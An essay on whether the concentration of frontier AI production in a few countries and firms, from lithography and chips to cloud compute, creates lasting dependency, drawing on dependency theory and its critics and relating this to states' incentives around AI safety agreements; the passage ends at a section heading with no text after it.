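# Does concentrated frontier AI create lasting global dependency, and what would that mean for safety agreements?

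## Who makes frontier AI, and what it would mean to depend on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and software, interpret images, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model for customers takes more of these chips. This processing power is called compute, and frontier models need so much of it that only a few companies can afford it.

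Most of those companies are American or Chinese. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. France, Canada and Britain had one each. Such counts depend on the definition. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the AI supply chain, drew on the same underlying database but counted 164 "frontier" models for 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. So the order of the two leaders flips with the definition, while their joint dominance does not. (In quality they are close: the best American model led the best Chinese one by under three percentage points in early 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).)

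How a developer releases a model matters as much as where the developer is based. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse to serve them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without permission. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI tracked in 2025, 45 were available only or mainly through the developer's servers.

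### The supply chain

The supply chain for these models includes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes every machine that can print them.

The next layer is fabrication, where factories turn wafers into chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those figures include older and simpler chips, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. That dominance is weakening slightly. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products from the newest generation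 of manufacturing, known as 2-nanometre, on the market before TSMC did, though these were a laptop processor and a phone chip. TSMC has also begun production in the United States.

An AI chip needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). TSMC then does about 90% of the advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor on a single base. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, shows that four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80 to 85% of the packaging and took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. Any country that wants to build its own AI chips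 from these parts has to wait behind them for supply. China was a large buyer of this memory until American export controls stopped the trade. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the rules tightened.

Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips. Akimitsu puts the top firm's share of AI accelerators, the processors specialised for AI, at 86%, while Stanford HAI gives Nvidia just over 60% of the world's AI compute. The difference probably comes from Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's main designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

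Most of these chips end up with cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out their capacity. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on rented computing of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. The United States has received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and China about 10%. The Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025, but estimates of the number of smuggled chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

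Heavy use of AI applications, such as products for hospitals, banks and schools, is evidently no sign that a country can make AI itself. *Global AI* (Yadav, 2026) places the largest and fastest-growing groups of users in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and their neighbours. Some 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranks 24th.

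American AI companies attract far more private investment than Chinese ones, but the gap between the two countries is smaller on other measures. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. That overstates the gap because it leaves out Chinese state investment funds, which had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The gap is also smaller in spending on buildings and equipment. The rating agency Moody's expected the six largest American operators to spend $785 billion, about six times the Chinese total, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would spend over $720 billion in 2026,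 nearly three times the level of two years before. The gap is smaller still in the total electrical capacity of data centres, including those not used for AI. The United States had 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and China had 28.

The American lead over China therefore ranges from twofold to twentyfold, depending on the measure. The share of AI compute is probably the best single guide to the ability to train frontier models, and by that measure the lead is about seven to one.

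### How concentrated each layer is

Akimitsu's contribution was to put the layers on one scale, with figures as of July 2026. The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard tool of competition authorities. Take each supplier's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so large shares count for much more than small ones. A monopolist scores 10,000, and American regulators treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, with shares of 57, 22 and 21%, the index is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. With the mid-2026 shares, it falls to about 3,900. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated, in this case about two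 and a half.

On this scale, concentration rises from the user back towards the raw materials. Use of frontier models scores 1,149, cloud 1,410, chip-design software 2,030, memory 4,174, packaging 8,100 and extreme ultraviolet lithography 10,000. Further upstream, gallium, a metal used in chips, scores 9,804 because China produces 99% of the world's supply. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate over competition between AI companies concerns the least concentrated part of the chain, and that the most concentrated parts are under foreign or state control, where antitrust law cannot reach them.

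Some of the inputs are weak, as Akimitsu acknowledges. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, one platform that passes customers' requests on to many models, and may not resemble the market at large. A bigger difficulty, for anyone interested in relations between states, is that the index counts companies at one end of the chain and countries at the other. Akimitsu's own numbers show how much this matters. The developers of frontier models score around 490 by company and 5,539 by country, up from 2,977 in 2023. (The 5,539 rests on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026; the shares for the whole of 2025 give about 4,000, which is still a clear rise.)

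The same calculation works for the other layers. The country index in the table below uses the squares of national shares from Akimitsu, Epoch AI and Counterpoint Research. For memory, each company's share counts toward its home country.

| Layer | Index by company | Index by country | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model developers, 2025 | about 490 | about 4,000 | China, narrowly ahead of the US |
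| Cloud revenue (company), AI compute (country) | 1,410 | about 5,300 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory, mid-2026 | about 3,900 | about 7,200 | South Korea |
| Leading-edge fabrication | no figure | about 8,500 | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 | Netherlands |

Measured by country, then, the whole chain is highly concentrated, and the slope that Akimitsu found is much gentler. Different countries hold different layers. The United States and China are the producer states, meaning they host frontier developers, but both buy many of their upstream inputs from other countries.

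### Three meanings of dependence

No country makes everything it needs for AI, so all of them could be called dependent, and in that broad sense the word explains nothing. "Dependence" has at least three meanings. Suppose a middle-income country's public hospitals use a foreign company's model to read scans, sort incoming patients and draft discharge letters.

In the weakest sense of dependence, the country's hospitals buy AI from a foreign supplier. They very likely import their scanners too, and are better off for it. If a rival offers a better model next year, they switch.

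A second meaning of dependency is exposure to being cut off, which requires more conditions to hold. Somebody abroad, either the company or its government, must be able to stop the service. The hospitals must have no substitute they can bring in before patients come to harm. They must also be unable to go back to the old way of working, perhaps because they no longer employ enough radiologists. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how a customer gets into this position. It fits its data, routines, security procedures and staff training to one supplier, and each adjustment makes leaving harder. Marciniak is writing about rights in the European Union, and sees the greatest danger where an important service comes from a provider that is hard to replace and whose decisions are opaque, with no effective way for users to have them reviewed.

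An input's price is a poor guide to how much a buyer depends on it. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics: when an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the final product rises by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If a model accounts for 2% of a hospital's spending, doubling the fee adds about 2% to the budget, but losing the model altogether could close the radiology department. Gallium likewise adds almost nothing to the cost of a chip but has no ready replacement. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can deny it to others, and it is dangerous because that supplier can threaten to refuse.

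In the third meaning, which twentieth-century dependency theorists used to describe the world economy, one country's development shapes another's in a way that tends to reproduce itself. For the hospitals, this would mean that using the foreign model makes the country less able to produce or direct such technology later. The hospitals' fees could fund the supplier's next model, and doctors' corrections could improve a product that someone else owns. Local firms that might have built medical software could find no hospital willing to buy it, and their engineers could emigrate or become resellers. The supplier could choose which languages and diseases to work on with richer customers in mind. If the hospitals' demand instead gives local firms a market and a place to learn, the country is still importing, and may still be exposed, but it is not dependent in this sense.

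In practice, a country can meet some of these conditions and not others. The United States is badly exposed to a stoppage in Taiwan, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands sets the course of American development. Epoch AI estimates that China is about 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Conversely, a country that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is safe from having that model switched off, but its software industry could still decline. The concentration figures show that countries buy a great deal from abroad and are probably exposed. They cannot show dependency in the third sense, because that is a claim about change over time.

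### What "lasting" means, and why it matters for safety agreements

A gap is lasting if it survives both several generations of the technology and the follower's own efforts to close it.

Generations matter because AI hardware ages so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Three years at that pace would multiply it by almost 16, so today's national totals will soon describe a small part of the world's stock. It is also easy to mistake turnover between companies for turnover between countries. South Korea's combined share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 79% to 83% in the year to mid-2026, even though SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50%, because Samsung gained more than SK Hynix lost.

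A supplier's lead is weak evidence of lasting dependency if nobody has tried to close the gap. China's near-monopoly on gallium, for example, has no basis in geology. The metal is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Akimitsu points out that Western plants handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up production when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Companies have announced recovery projects in half a dozen countries only since China imposed export licences in 2023, so the monopoly has barely been tested. Huawei, by contrast, is trying very hard to catch up with Nvidia, yet Epoch AI expects its output to drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. That gap does seem to persist despite effort, but American export controls are helping to maintain it, and the US could repeal them.

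Whether China is catching up with the United States in data-centre capacity also depends on how the gap is measured. The International Energy Agency projects, according to Caixin Global, that American capacity will reach 100 gigawatts in 2030 and Chinese capacity 67. The ratio between them would shrink from about 1.9 to 1.5, while the difference would grow from 24 gigawatts to 33. Someone who cares about market share will call that catching up, but someone who thinks the largest single training run decides who leads may not.

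The concentration of frontier AI affects safety agreements because it determines who would have to join them. A safety agreement is a commitment among states, or among companies, to limit or check the development of dangerous AI, meaning models that could, for example, break into critical computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or act in ways their developers cannot control. It might cap the compute used for training, require tests before release, bar the publication of certain model parameters, or open data centres to inspectors. Such limits restrain only those who could otherwise build these systems. If only two states can, an agreement between them covers most of the danger, and a handful of suppliers can help enforce it, since AI chips come from very few factories and are hard to hide in large quantities. An agreement between two states does not hold for long if twenty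 can build the systems.

The first question is whether the concentration of frontier AI creates lasting dependency, or whether followers will catch up, as South Korea and Taiwan once did in manufacturing. The second is how this affects a state's reasons to race for the frontier, join a safety agreement, stay outside one, or join and then break it. The second depends on the first, partly through what governments expect. A government that expects to catch up within ten years can accept limits on frontier AI, and might welcome them because they slow the leaders down. A government that expects to keep relying on AI it can neither build nor control may see the same limits as making its dependence permanent, and will want either to advance before they take effect or to be compensated for accepting them. Regardless of what governments expect, if the producers' lead is temporary, an agreement will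 need more and more signatories as other states catch up.

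## The view that dependency reproduces itself

Dependency theory took shape in Latin America after the Second World War. It held that trade and foreign investment, on the terms available, helped keep poor countries behind. Many economists at the time expected trade and investment to help poor countries pass through the same stages of growth as rich ones. Dependency theorists called the economies that control advanced production the "core" and used "periphery" for economies whose growth the core shapes.

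Dependency theorists disagreed about how the core keeps its lead, and their differences matter a good deal for AI. A mechanism that depends on the prices of commodities such as coffee may have no counterpart in the prices of AI services, while one that depends on patents and machine designs might fit AI better than it fitted the factories of the 1960s.

### Falling export prices

The oldest mechanism concerns the terms of trade, meaning the quantity of imports that a given quantity of exports will buy. Nineteenth-century economists expected manufactures to grow cheaper against farm products. In 1950 two economists at the United Nations argued that the opposite had happened: Raúl Prebisch, a former head of Argentina's central bank, and Hans Singer, a German-born economist working in New York. The long-run figures were Singer's, and Prebisch relied wholly on them, as Toye and Toye (2003) show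 in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*. (Prebisch had calculated in 1934 that Argentina needed to export 73% more than before the Depression to buy the same manufactures, but he treated that as an effect of the slump.)

Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, reported that by the 1930s a given quantity of food and raw materials bought only 63% of the manufactures it had once bought. Exporters therefore had to ship 58.6% more to get the same goods. His text dates the comparison from the 1860s, but the figure matches his table only if the comparison starts in the late 1870s. With that starting date, the decline is about 0.8% a year.

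He was puzzled that productivity had grown faster in industry than in primary production (farming and mining). If competition had passed those gains on, manufactures would have become cheaper and the periphery would have benefited without building factories. He illustrated the point with invented numbers, in which output per worker rises from 100 to 120 in primary production and from 100 to 160 in industry. In one case, prices fall in line with costs. In the other, primary producers' incomes rise in step with their productivity, while industrial incomes rise faster than industrial productivity, to 180. The table shows the finished goods each side can buy in each case.

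| | Primary producers | Industrial producers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the productivity gains | 100 | 100 |
| Prices fall in line with costs | 140 | 140 |
| Industrial incomes outrun productivity | 112 | 168 |

The last two rows both total 280, so the world is equally productive in each and only the division changes. Primary producers still end up 12% better off than they began. Prebisch claimed that the gap widens, which can happen even while everyone gets richer.

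Prebisch argued that industrial incomes rise faster than productivity because of how wages and prices move in booms and slumps. In a boom, the prices of primary products rise faster than those of manufactures, and some of the core's profits flow to the periphery. Another part goes into wages in the core, because employers compete for workers and trade unions press for more. When a slump comes, those workers resist wage cuts, so the core's buyers push harder to lower the prices of raw materials. Farm and mine workers in the periphery had little organisation, so incomes there fall by more than they rose in the preceding boom.

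Singer put more weight on demand. As people grow richer they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and industry learns to use less raw material or replace it with synthetics. He also pointed out that foreign-owned mines and plantations were often part of the investing country's economy in everything but location, because the skills and supplier firms developed elsewhere and the profits were reinvested there.

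A slow decline adds up. If export prices fall by 1% a year against import prices, then after 50 years a unit of exports buys

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

of what it used to buy, or about 60%. The same imports take 1 / 0.605 ≈ 1.65 times the exports, which is 65% more. A country whose export volume grew by 1% a year would have spent half a century standing still. One whose volume grew by 3% a year could buy more than two and a half times as much as before, in spite of the falling price. So falling prices close the trap only if volumes cannot grow quickly, and that is where Singer's argument about weak demand has to carry the load.

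### What happened to commodity prices

Economists have argued over the price record ever since. Toye and Toye cite an estimated decline of about 1% a year for the four decades after the Second World War. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2010) examined the prices of 25 commodities individually, going back to the seventeenth century. Eleven showed a significant downward trend over all or part of the period, while the other fourteen did not.

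The same economists later combined 23 of the series into a single index running from 1650 to 2014. In *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates* (2016) they found that commodity prices had fallen against manufactures by just under 0.9% a year, which would leave a unit of exports buying about 64% as much after 50 years. But when they fitted a single trend to the years from 1900 to 2008, they could not distinguish it from zero, because prices had swung so widely. (An older index, which most researchers use, does show a significant fall over those years.)

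Their results make more sense once they let the trend change direction. They found breaks around 1820, 1872 and 1946. Prices showed no significant fall between the first two dates, when industrial countries' demand for raw materials was growing fast. Since 1946 prices have fallen by about 1.4% a year, fast enough to halve an exporter's purchasing power in 50 years. But the index also jumped in 1946, by roughly 60% according to the fitted equation, which is enough to cancel some 35 years of the later decline. Starting the series just before the war therefore gives a very different trend from starting it just after.

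Prebisch also regretted that his indexes took no account of improvements in the quality of manufactured goods. A tractor of the 1930s, for example, did much more than a steam plough of the 1870s. Harvey and colleagues used a measure of manufacturing prices that partly allows for this, but the figures probably still overstate how much exporters lost. The downward drift seems real on average, but it is slow and many commodities don't show it. On its own it looks too weak to explain why some countries stayed poor for a century.

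### Underdevelopment as a product of trade

Other dependency theorists were less interested in prices. Andre Gunder Frank, an economist who taught in Chile, blamed the whole relationship between richer and poorer economies. *The Development of Underdevelopment* (Frank, 1966) distinguished undeveloped countries, as Europe's once were, from underdeveloped ones, which he thought had become that way through contact with richer economies. He described a chain in which each metropolis draws income from its satellites and shapes them to its own needs. The chain also runs within countries, from the national capital to the provinces.

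Frank's clearest case was Brazil, where the north-east, the mining interior of Minas Gerais and the Amazonian north each prospered as export regions, then decayed when foreign buyers lost interest. São Paulo built up its industry during the two world wars and the Depression, when ties with the core economies were weak. Frank expected São Paulo to become dependent on the core again, and concluded that poor countries could now develop only by staying out of most ties with it.

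The pattern is striking, but mining and plantation regions also decline in rich countries when the ore runs out or tastes change. To show that integration caused the decline, Frank would need similar regions that stayed outside the world economy and fared better. But he held that capitalism had already penetrated even the most isolated places, so by his own account there are no such regions. His best remaining evidence is São Paulo's wartime growth, but changes in trade may not explain it because war changes many other things too.

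The Brazilian economist Theotonio Dos Santos gave the definition of dependence that later writers quote most. *The Structure of Dependence* (Dos Santos, 1970) calls a country dependent when its economy is conditioned by the development and expansion of another economy to which it is subject. The dominant country can grow on its own, while the dependent one grows "only as a reflection of that expansion". Dos Santos accepted that the immediate effect could be good or bad.

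He distinguished three historical forms. Under colonial dependence, European states and merchants held monopolies over trade, land, mines and labour. Financial-industrial dependence followed at the end of the nineteenth century, when investors from the core paid for mines and plantations whose output went back to the core. After 1945 came technological-industrial dependence, in which multinational companies built factories in poor countries to serve the local market. To an observer this last form looks like development, since there are factories and the country makes its own refrigerators. Dos Santos thought it renewed dependence in a loop:

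1. The new factories need imported machines and materials, which the country must pay for in foreign currency.
2. Only the old export sector earns that currency, so the government has to preserve it, along with the power of the landowners and foreign companies that control it.
3. Patents cover the machines. The companies that hold them charge royalties or, more often, decline to sell and bring the machines in as their own investment. Many are machines that factories in the core have already replaced.
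4. Royalties and profits leave the country, foreign currency runs short again, and the government has to invite more loans and more foreign investment.

Dos Santos's figures are for American companies in Latin America. Between 1946 and 1967 they brought in $5.4 billion of new capital for direct investment and sent home $14.8 billion in profits, or about $2.70 for every dollar brought in. That ratio is less damning than it sounds, because profits come from the whole stock of past investment, and long-established investors normally take out more than they are still putting in. The stock had reached $10.2 billion by 1967, and Dos Santos put the outflow at a steady 10% or so of it. His figures on how the companies funded their investment are stronger evidence of dependency. Between 1957 and 1964, only 11.8% of the money they invested in the region came from the United States, while almost three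 quarters came from their own earnings and depreciation funds in Latin America, so the region's customers were largely paying for the expansion of foreign-owned firms.

Immanuel Wallerstein, an American sociologist, moved the argument from single countries to the system as a whole in *The Modern World-System* (1974). He placed a semi-periphery between the core and the periphery, made up of middling countries that lose income to the core and gain it from the periphery. The most profitable production clusters in the core, where strong states protect it. Peripheral states are too weak to do the same. The semi-periphery stabilizes the system because its countries have something to lose and so do not join the poorest countries against the richest. In his view, the tiers remain even when individual countries move between them.

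Wallerstein's version is hard to refute because its defenders can describe South Korea's growth as a change of place within an intact hierarchy. Even if they are right, a government deciding on its own AI policy mostly wants to know whether its country can change places. Critics of the dependency school took the rise of South Korea and Taiwan as proof that a country can. Within the school, Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto held that a dependent country could industrialise on terms it had bargained for.

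### The same argument about AI

Writers who apply these ideas to AI describe a circuit in which people in poorer countries supply data and do low-paid annotation (labelling images, transcribing speech or rating a model's answers) that developers use for training. Companies in the core turn this material into models and sell the finished service back to those countries. The profits and the decisions about what to build stay in the core.

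*A Comprehensive and Critical Literature Review of Dependency Theory* (2025) calls this "digital dependency", in which peripheral countries exchange raw data and cheap labour for access to software that others own. An August 2026 conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Global Inequality*, uses Wallerstein's terms, arguing that AI reorganises the relation between core and periphery and lets Northern technology firms push economic, social and ecological burdens onto the Global South. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* describes AI as a form of digital colonialism that concentrates wealth in a mostly Northern elite.

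The comparison treats data like copper and AI models like machinery, though some parts of it are much stronger than others.

The data link is weaker than the word "extraction" suggests. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) is about economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. One of Okolo and Raji's main complaints is that developers train models on too little data from these countries, so the models work badly there. The complaint is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same countries' data are the industry's raw material. Also, unlike copper, data remain with the country after a company copies them.

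The argument applies better to data that come from use. When a company learns from the requests and corrections of its many users in India or Nigeria, it gets useful data without paying for them. This makes the users' countries less able to build their own systems if no one else can collect similar data, and local firms with few customers mostly can't.

The best-known evidence on pay for data annotation comes from Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, the American outsourcing company Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour, which also had to cover its other costs. The workers received between a tenth and a sixth of what OpenAI paid. Prebisch's explanation of low wages in the periphery applies fairly well here, because the workers have little organisation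 and a company can move labelling to another country far more easily than a mine.

Low pay alone does not establish dependency, since companies hire at low wages wherever people have few better options. It is more useful to ask, as Singer did about plantations, whether the work leaves skills and supplier firms behind. Workers who rate thousands of answers to someone else's specification probably learn little about how to train a model, though people who run a labelling company might learn more. It is also hard to name a country whose economy depends on annotation as Chile's depended on copper.

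The core may also stop needing poorer countries' work. Dos Santos observed that industry was replacing raw materials with synthetic ones, and Frank feared that synthetic coffee would destroy Brazil's coffee economy, though it did not. AI developers already use models to write training text and to grade answers that people used to grade. If this goes far enough, poorer countries will resemble the abandoned export regions Frank described more than a colony at its most useful. They would lose even their low wages, along with any leverage the work gave them.

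**Environmental costs.** *Artificial intelligence colonialism* also counts damage from mining and data centres in the Global South. Mining is a fair example, since Okolo and Raji mention pollution in Congo and the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 treats environmental harm as a separate risk category. Data centres are a poor example for now, because by Okolo and Raji's figures the United States has almost half of them and most of the world's AI compute. Most of the electricity and water that data centres use therefore comes from the core itself.

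The comparison with Prebisch fails outright on prices. His mechanism requires the periphery's imports to become more expensive relative to its exports, but the price of a given AI capability has fallen fast. Suppose an annotator's hourly wage drops by 10% in a year while the price of that capability halves. The terms of trade then improve sharply for the importer, because an hour's work buys 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as much AI as before.

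The advantage shrinks for a buyer who always needs the newest model, because the price of being at the frontier does not fall in the same way. Cheaper imports also create a problem that dependency theorists would recognise. A hospital in Lagos gains when an imported model gets cheaper, but a Nigerian company trying to sell the hospital a home-grown model has to match the new price. Prebisch's argument does little to support that company, because he accepted that if the prices of manufactures had fallen in line with productivity, Latin America would have had no economic reason to industrialise. The case for building AI at home while imports keep getting cheaper therefore has to rest on developing the skills and supplier firms that Singer found missing around foreign-owned mines, and cheap imports may keep those from forming.

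**Profits.** Dos Santos's account of profits and royalties fits AI well. Fees for closed models and rented computing go mostly to the few American and Chinese companies that sell them. Okolo and Raji report that the same two countries also hold most AI patents, with China holding 69.7% and the United States 14.2%.

AI dependency differs in two ways from the dependency he described in Latin America. First, a large part of the income from AI hardware goes to South Korea and Taiwan, which were poor when he was writing, so the group of core countries that collects the profits has changed. Second, the sums are smaller relative to the buyer's economy. In his loop, profits and royalties took so much foreign currency out of the country that governments could not pay for machinery. A country that spends 2% of its hospital budget on a foreign model is far from such a shortage. It could reach one if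 AI came to do a large share of paid work, because the fees would then replace wages that people used to spend at home.

The dependency reading is strongest on control of design. Okolo and Raji describe countries adopting systems that developers built for other societies, which then become the standard regardless of local need. A company that earns most of its money in English has little reason to make its medical model work in Hausa. Customers can complain or switch to another foreign supplier, but they cannot change what the next model is for. Open-weight models give them a little more control, since a local team can retrain the models for its own language, but the original developer still decides what to release and when. In a bargain over AI safety, producer states could compensate dependent states for lost income, but the payment would not give those states a say over design.

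### Does the gap renew itself?

All of this could be true even if the gap were closing. Dependency in the full sense requires that relying on foreign AI make a country less able to produce its own. Okolo and Raji describe such a loop, in which leading companies attract the best researchers and most of the money, which strengthens their lead and lets them attract still more. They cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and note that universities in poorer countries often lack the computing equipment and specialist teachers to train replacements.

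Much of their other evidence points to older causes. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70% of children cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have access to the internet. These enormous obstacles to building an AI industry existed before frontier models. Frank would answer that earlier integration with the core produced them. He may be right about some countries, but their lack of AI would still be a result of those older obstacles rather than of AI itself. Okolo and Raji also see progress. India is building substantial capabilities, and they list Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos among the emerging centres of AI.

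The 2025 literature review draws on 183 sources and finds that digital technology deepens dependency. It is a good guide to what dependency theorists think about technology, but weak evidence that they are right, because of how it selected its sources. It searched for works that combined terms such as "core-periphery" or "neocolonialism" with terms such as "colonialism" or "extraction", and it excluded studies that treated the digital divide mainly as a problem of access. A researcher who found that imported software had helped local firms learn would probably not have used those terms. The review also places China in the "digital core" in one passage and in the semi-periphery in another. This is understandable for a country that has moved so far, but a theory of lasting dependency should explain the move.

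A stronger test would track similar countries over time to see whether those that adopted foreign AI fastest ended up with fewer or more local developers. Prebisch and Dos Santos would have expected different results. Although Prebisch was pessimistic about prices, he wrote that modern technique was "at the disposal of those with the capacity and perseverance to assimilate it". Dos Santos thought that patents and foreign ownership kept it out of reach.

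## The view that latecomers can catch up, and the East Asian cases

Critics attacked dependency theory well before South Korea and Taiwan became rich. Several were Marxists who shared Frank's and Dos Santos's hostility to capitalism but thought both men had misunderstood how it spreads.

### Warren, Lall and Brenner

Bill Warren, a British Marxist, made the boldest attack in a 1973 article, arguing that foreign capital was industrialising poor countries and that their emerging national capitalist economies would eventually break the West's hold over them. To support this, Warren (1978) reported in *The Postwar Economic Experience of the Third World* that income per person in developing countries grew by 2.4% a year in the 1950s, 2.6% in the 1960s and 3.8% between 1970 and 1974. The rate in today's rich countries was between 1% and about 3% a year during their own long industrialisation. Warren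 thought latecomers were doing better because they could borrow existing technology and sell into a much bigger world market.

These figures show that poor countries weren't stagnating, but they don't show that the gap with rich countries was closing. In Warren's own table, rich countries grew at rates of 2.8%, 4.1% and 3.2% in the same three periods. Compounded over the 24 years, the two sets of rates imply that the average poor country's income fell by about 15% relative to the average rich country's. O'Leary and McEachern's *Capitalist Recession and Industrialisation in the Third World*, a reply from a few years later, made the same point country by country. Of 90 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, only 17 gained on the average of the rich countries between 1950 and 1975. Nearly all of the 17 were oil exporters, countries with growing manufactured exports, or the trading cities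 of Hong Kong and Singapore.

Other critics questioned what Warren was counting. The economist Arghiri Emmanuel thought the only sensible measure of development was whether people lived better. In *Myths of Development versus Myths of Underdevelopment* (1974), he pointed out that manufacturing made up 28% of output in both Argentina and the United States, and 38% in Hong Kong, although Hong Kong was not the most developed of the three. Lipietz, in *Marx or Rostow*, granted that industry was spreading fast, though not everywhere. MERIP's *Warren's Revision of the Marxist Critique* (1983) objected that Warren had not separated the industry that imperialism fostered from industry with other origins. This is a serious gap because, if Korean factories grew up under Korean owners and behind Korean tariffs, they are evidence that latecomers can catch up, but poor evidence that foreign capital does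 it for them.

Sanjaya Lall, an Indian economist with some sympathy for the dependency school, made a more basic objection in *Is 'dependence' a useful concept in analysing underdevelopment?* (1975). He argued that the word "dependent" is useful only if dependent economies have some trait that the core economies lack, and if that trait harms their development. He thought the theory failed both conditions. Canada and Belgium, for instance, relied more heavily on foreign investment than India or Pakistan did, but nobody called them dependent. Kvangraven (2020) defends dependency theory in *Beyond the Stereotype* but accepts that Lall's criticism is fair against some writers. Frank, for example, treated reliance on exports as a mark of dependency, although many rich countries also rely on exports.

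Lall's test raises a problem for much of the writing on AI dependency. Britain and Kenya both buy most of their frontier AI from American companies. Anyone who calls Kenya dependent and Britain merely a customer has to explain how they differ. The difference is probably something like Britain's universities, investors or bargaining power, which it had long before it bought any AI.

Robert Brenner, an American historian, argued in 1977 that Frank and Wallerstein had explained development by trade when they should have explained it by class relations. His evidence came from early modern Europe, where the same growing market for grain had opposite effects in Poland and England. To export more grain, Polish lords made their serfs work more days, and yields barely improved. English tenant farmers had to compete for leases, so those who failed to raise their yields lost their land. On this view,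 a country's development depends much less on its position in world trade than on whether its own producers have to innovate to survive. If Brenner is right, it also matters who inside a country benefits from importing AI. A telecoms company with a comfortable business reselling an American model, for example, has no reason to pay for a local one.

### The advantages of starting late

The idea that backwardness has advantages comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Marx had written that the industrial country shows the less developed one its own future. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) called this a half-truth. He argued that a latecomer broadly follows the leader, but because it starts late, it grows at a different speed and builds different institutions.

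Latecomers industrialised by using institutions in place of what economists had taken to be preconditions for growth. England had industrialised with little help from banks or the state. Germany was short of capital, so large banks gathered savings and invested them in industry. Russia was even further behind, and there the state did this itself. *Alexander Gerschenkron*, a review essay by his student Fishlow (2003), lists what else tends to follow from greater backwardness: more coercion to hold down consumption, bigger plants, more machinery per worker, more reliance on borrowed technology, and less help from agriculture as a market for industry's products. When growth begins, it happens in a sudden spurt.

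This account describes how late industrialisation proceeds once it has started, but is much weaker on whether it will start. Fishlow notes that the many failures are more prominent now than they were in 1962, and that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the domestic groups that try to control an interventionist state. Landlords like those Brenner describes could capture a development bank as easily as a grain market.

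Kvangraven raises a different objection, that the term "late developer" suggests a country's only problem is having started late, when established leaders may have changed what is possible. There is evidence on both sides. Newcomers can borrow the leaders' technology, but the leaders also hold the customers, patents and engineers that newcomers need. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry.

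### Kvangraven's defence

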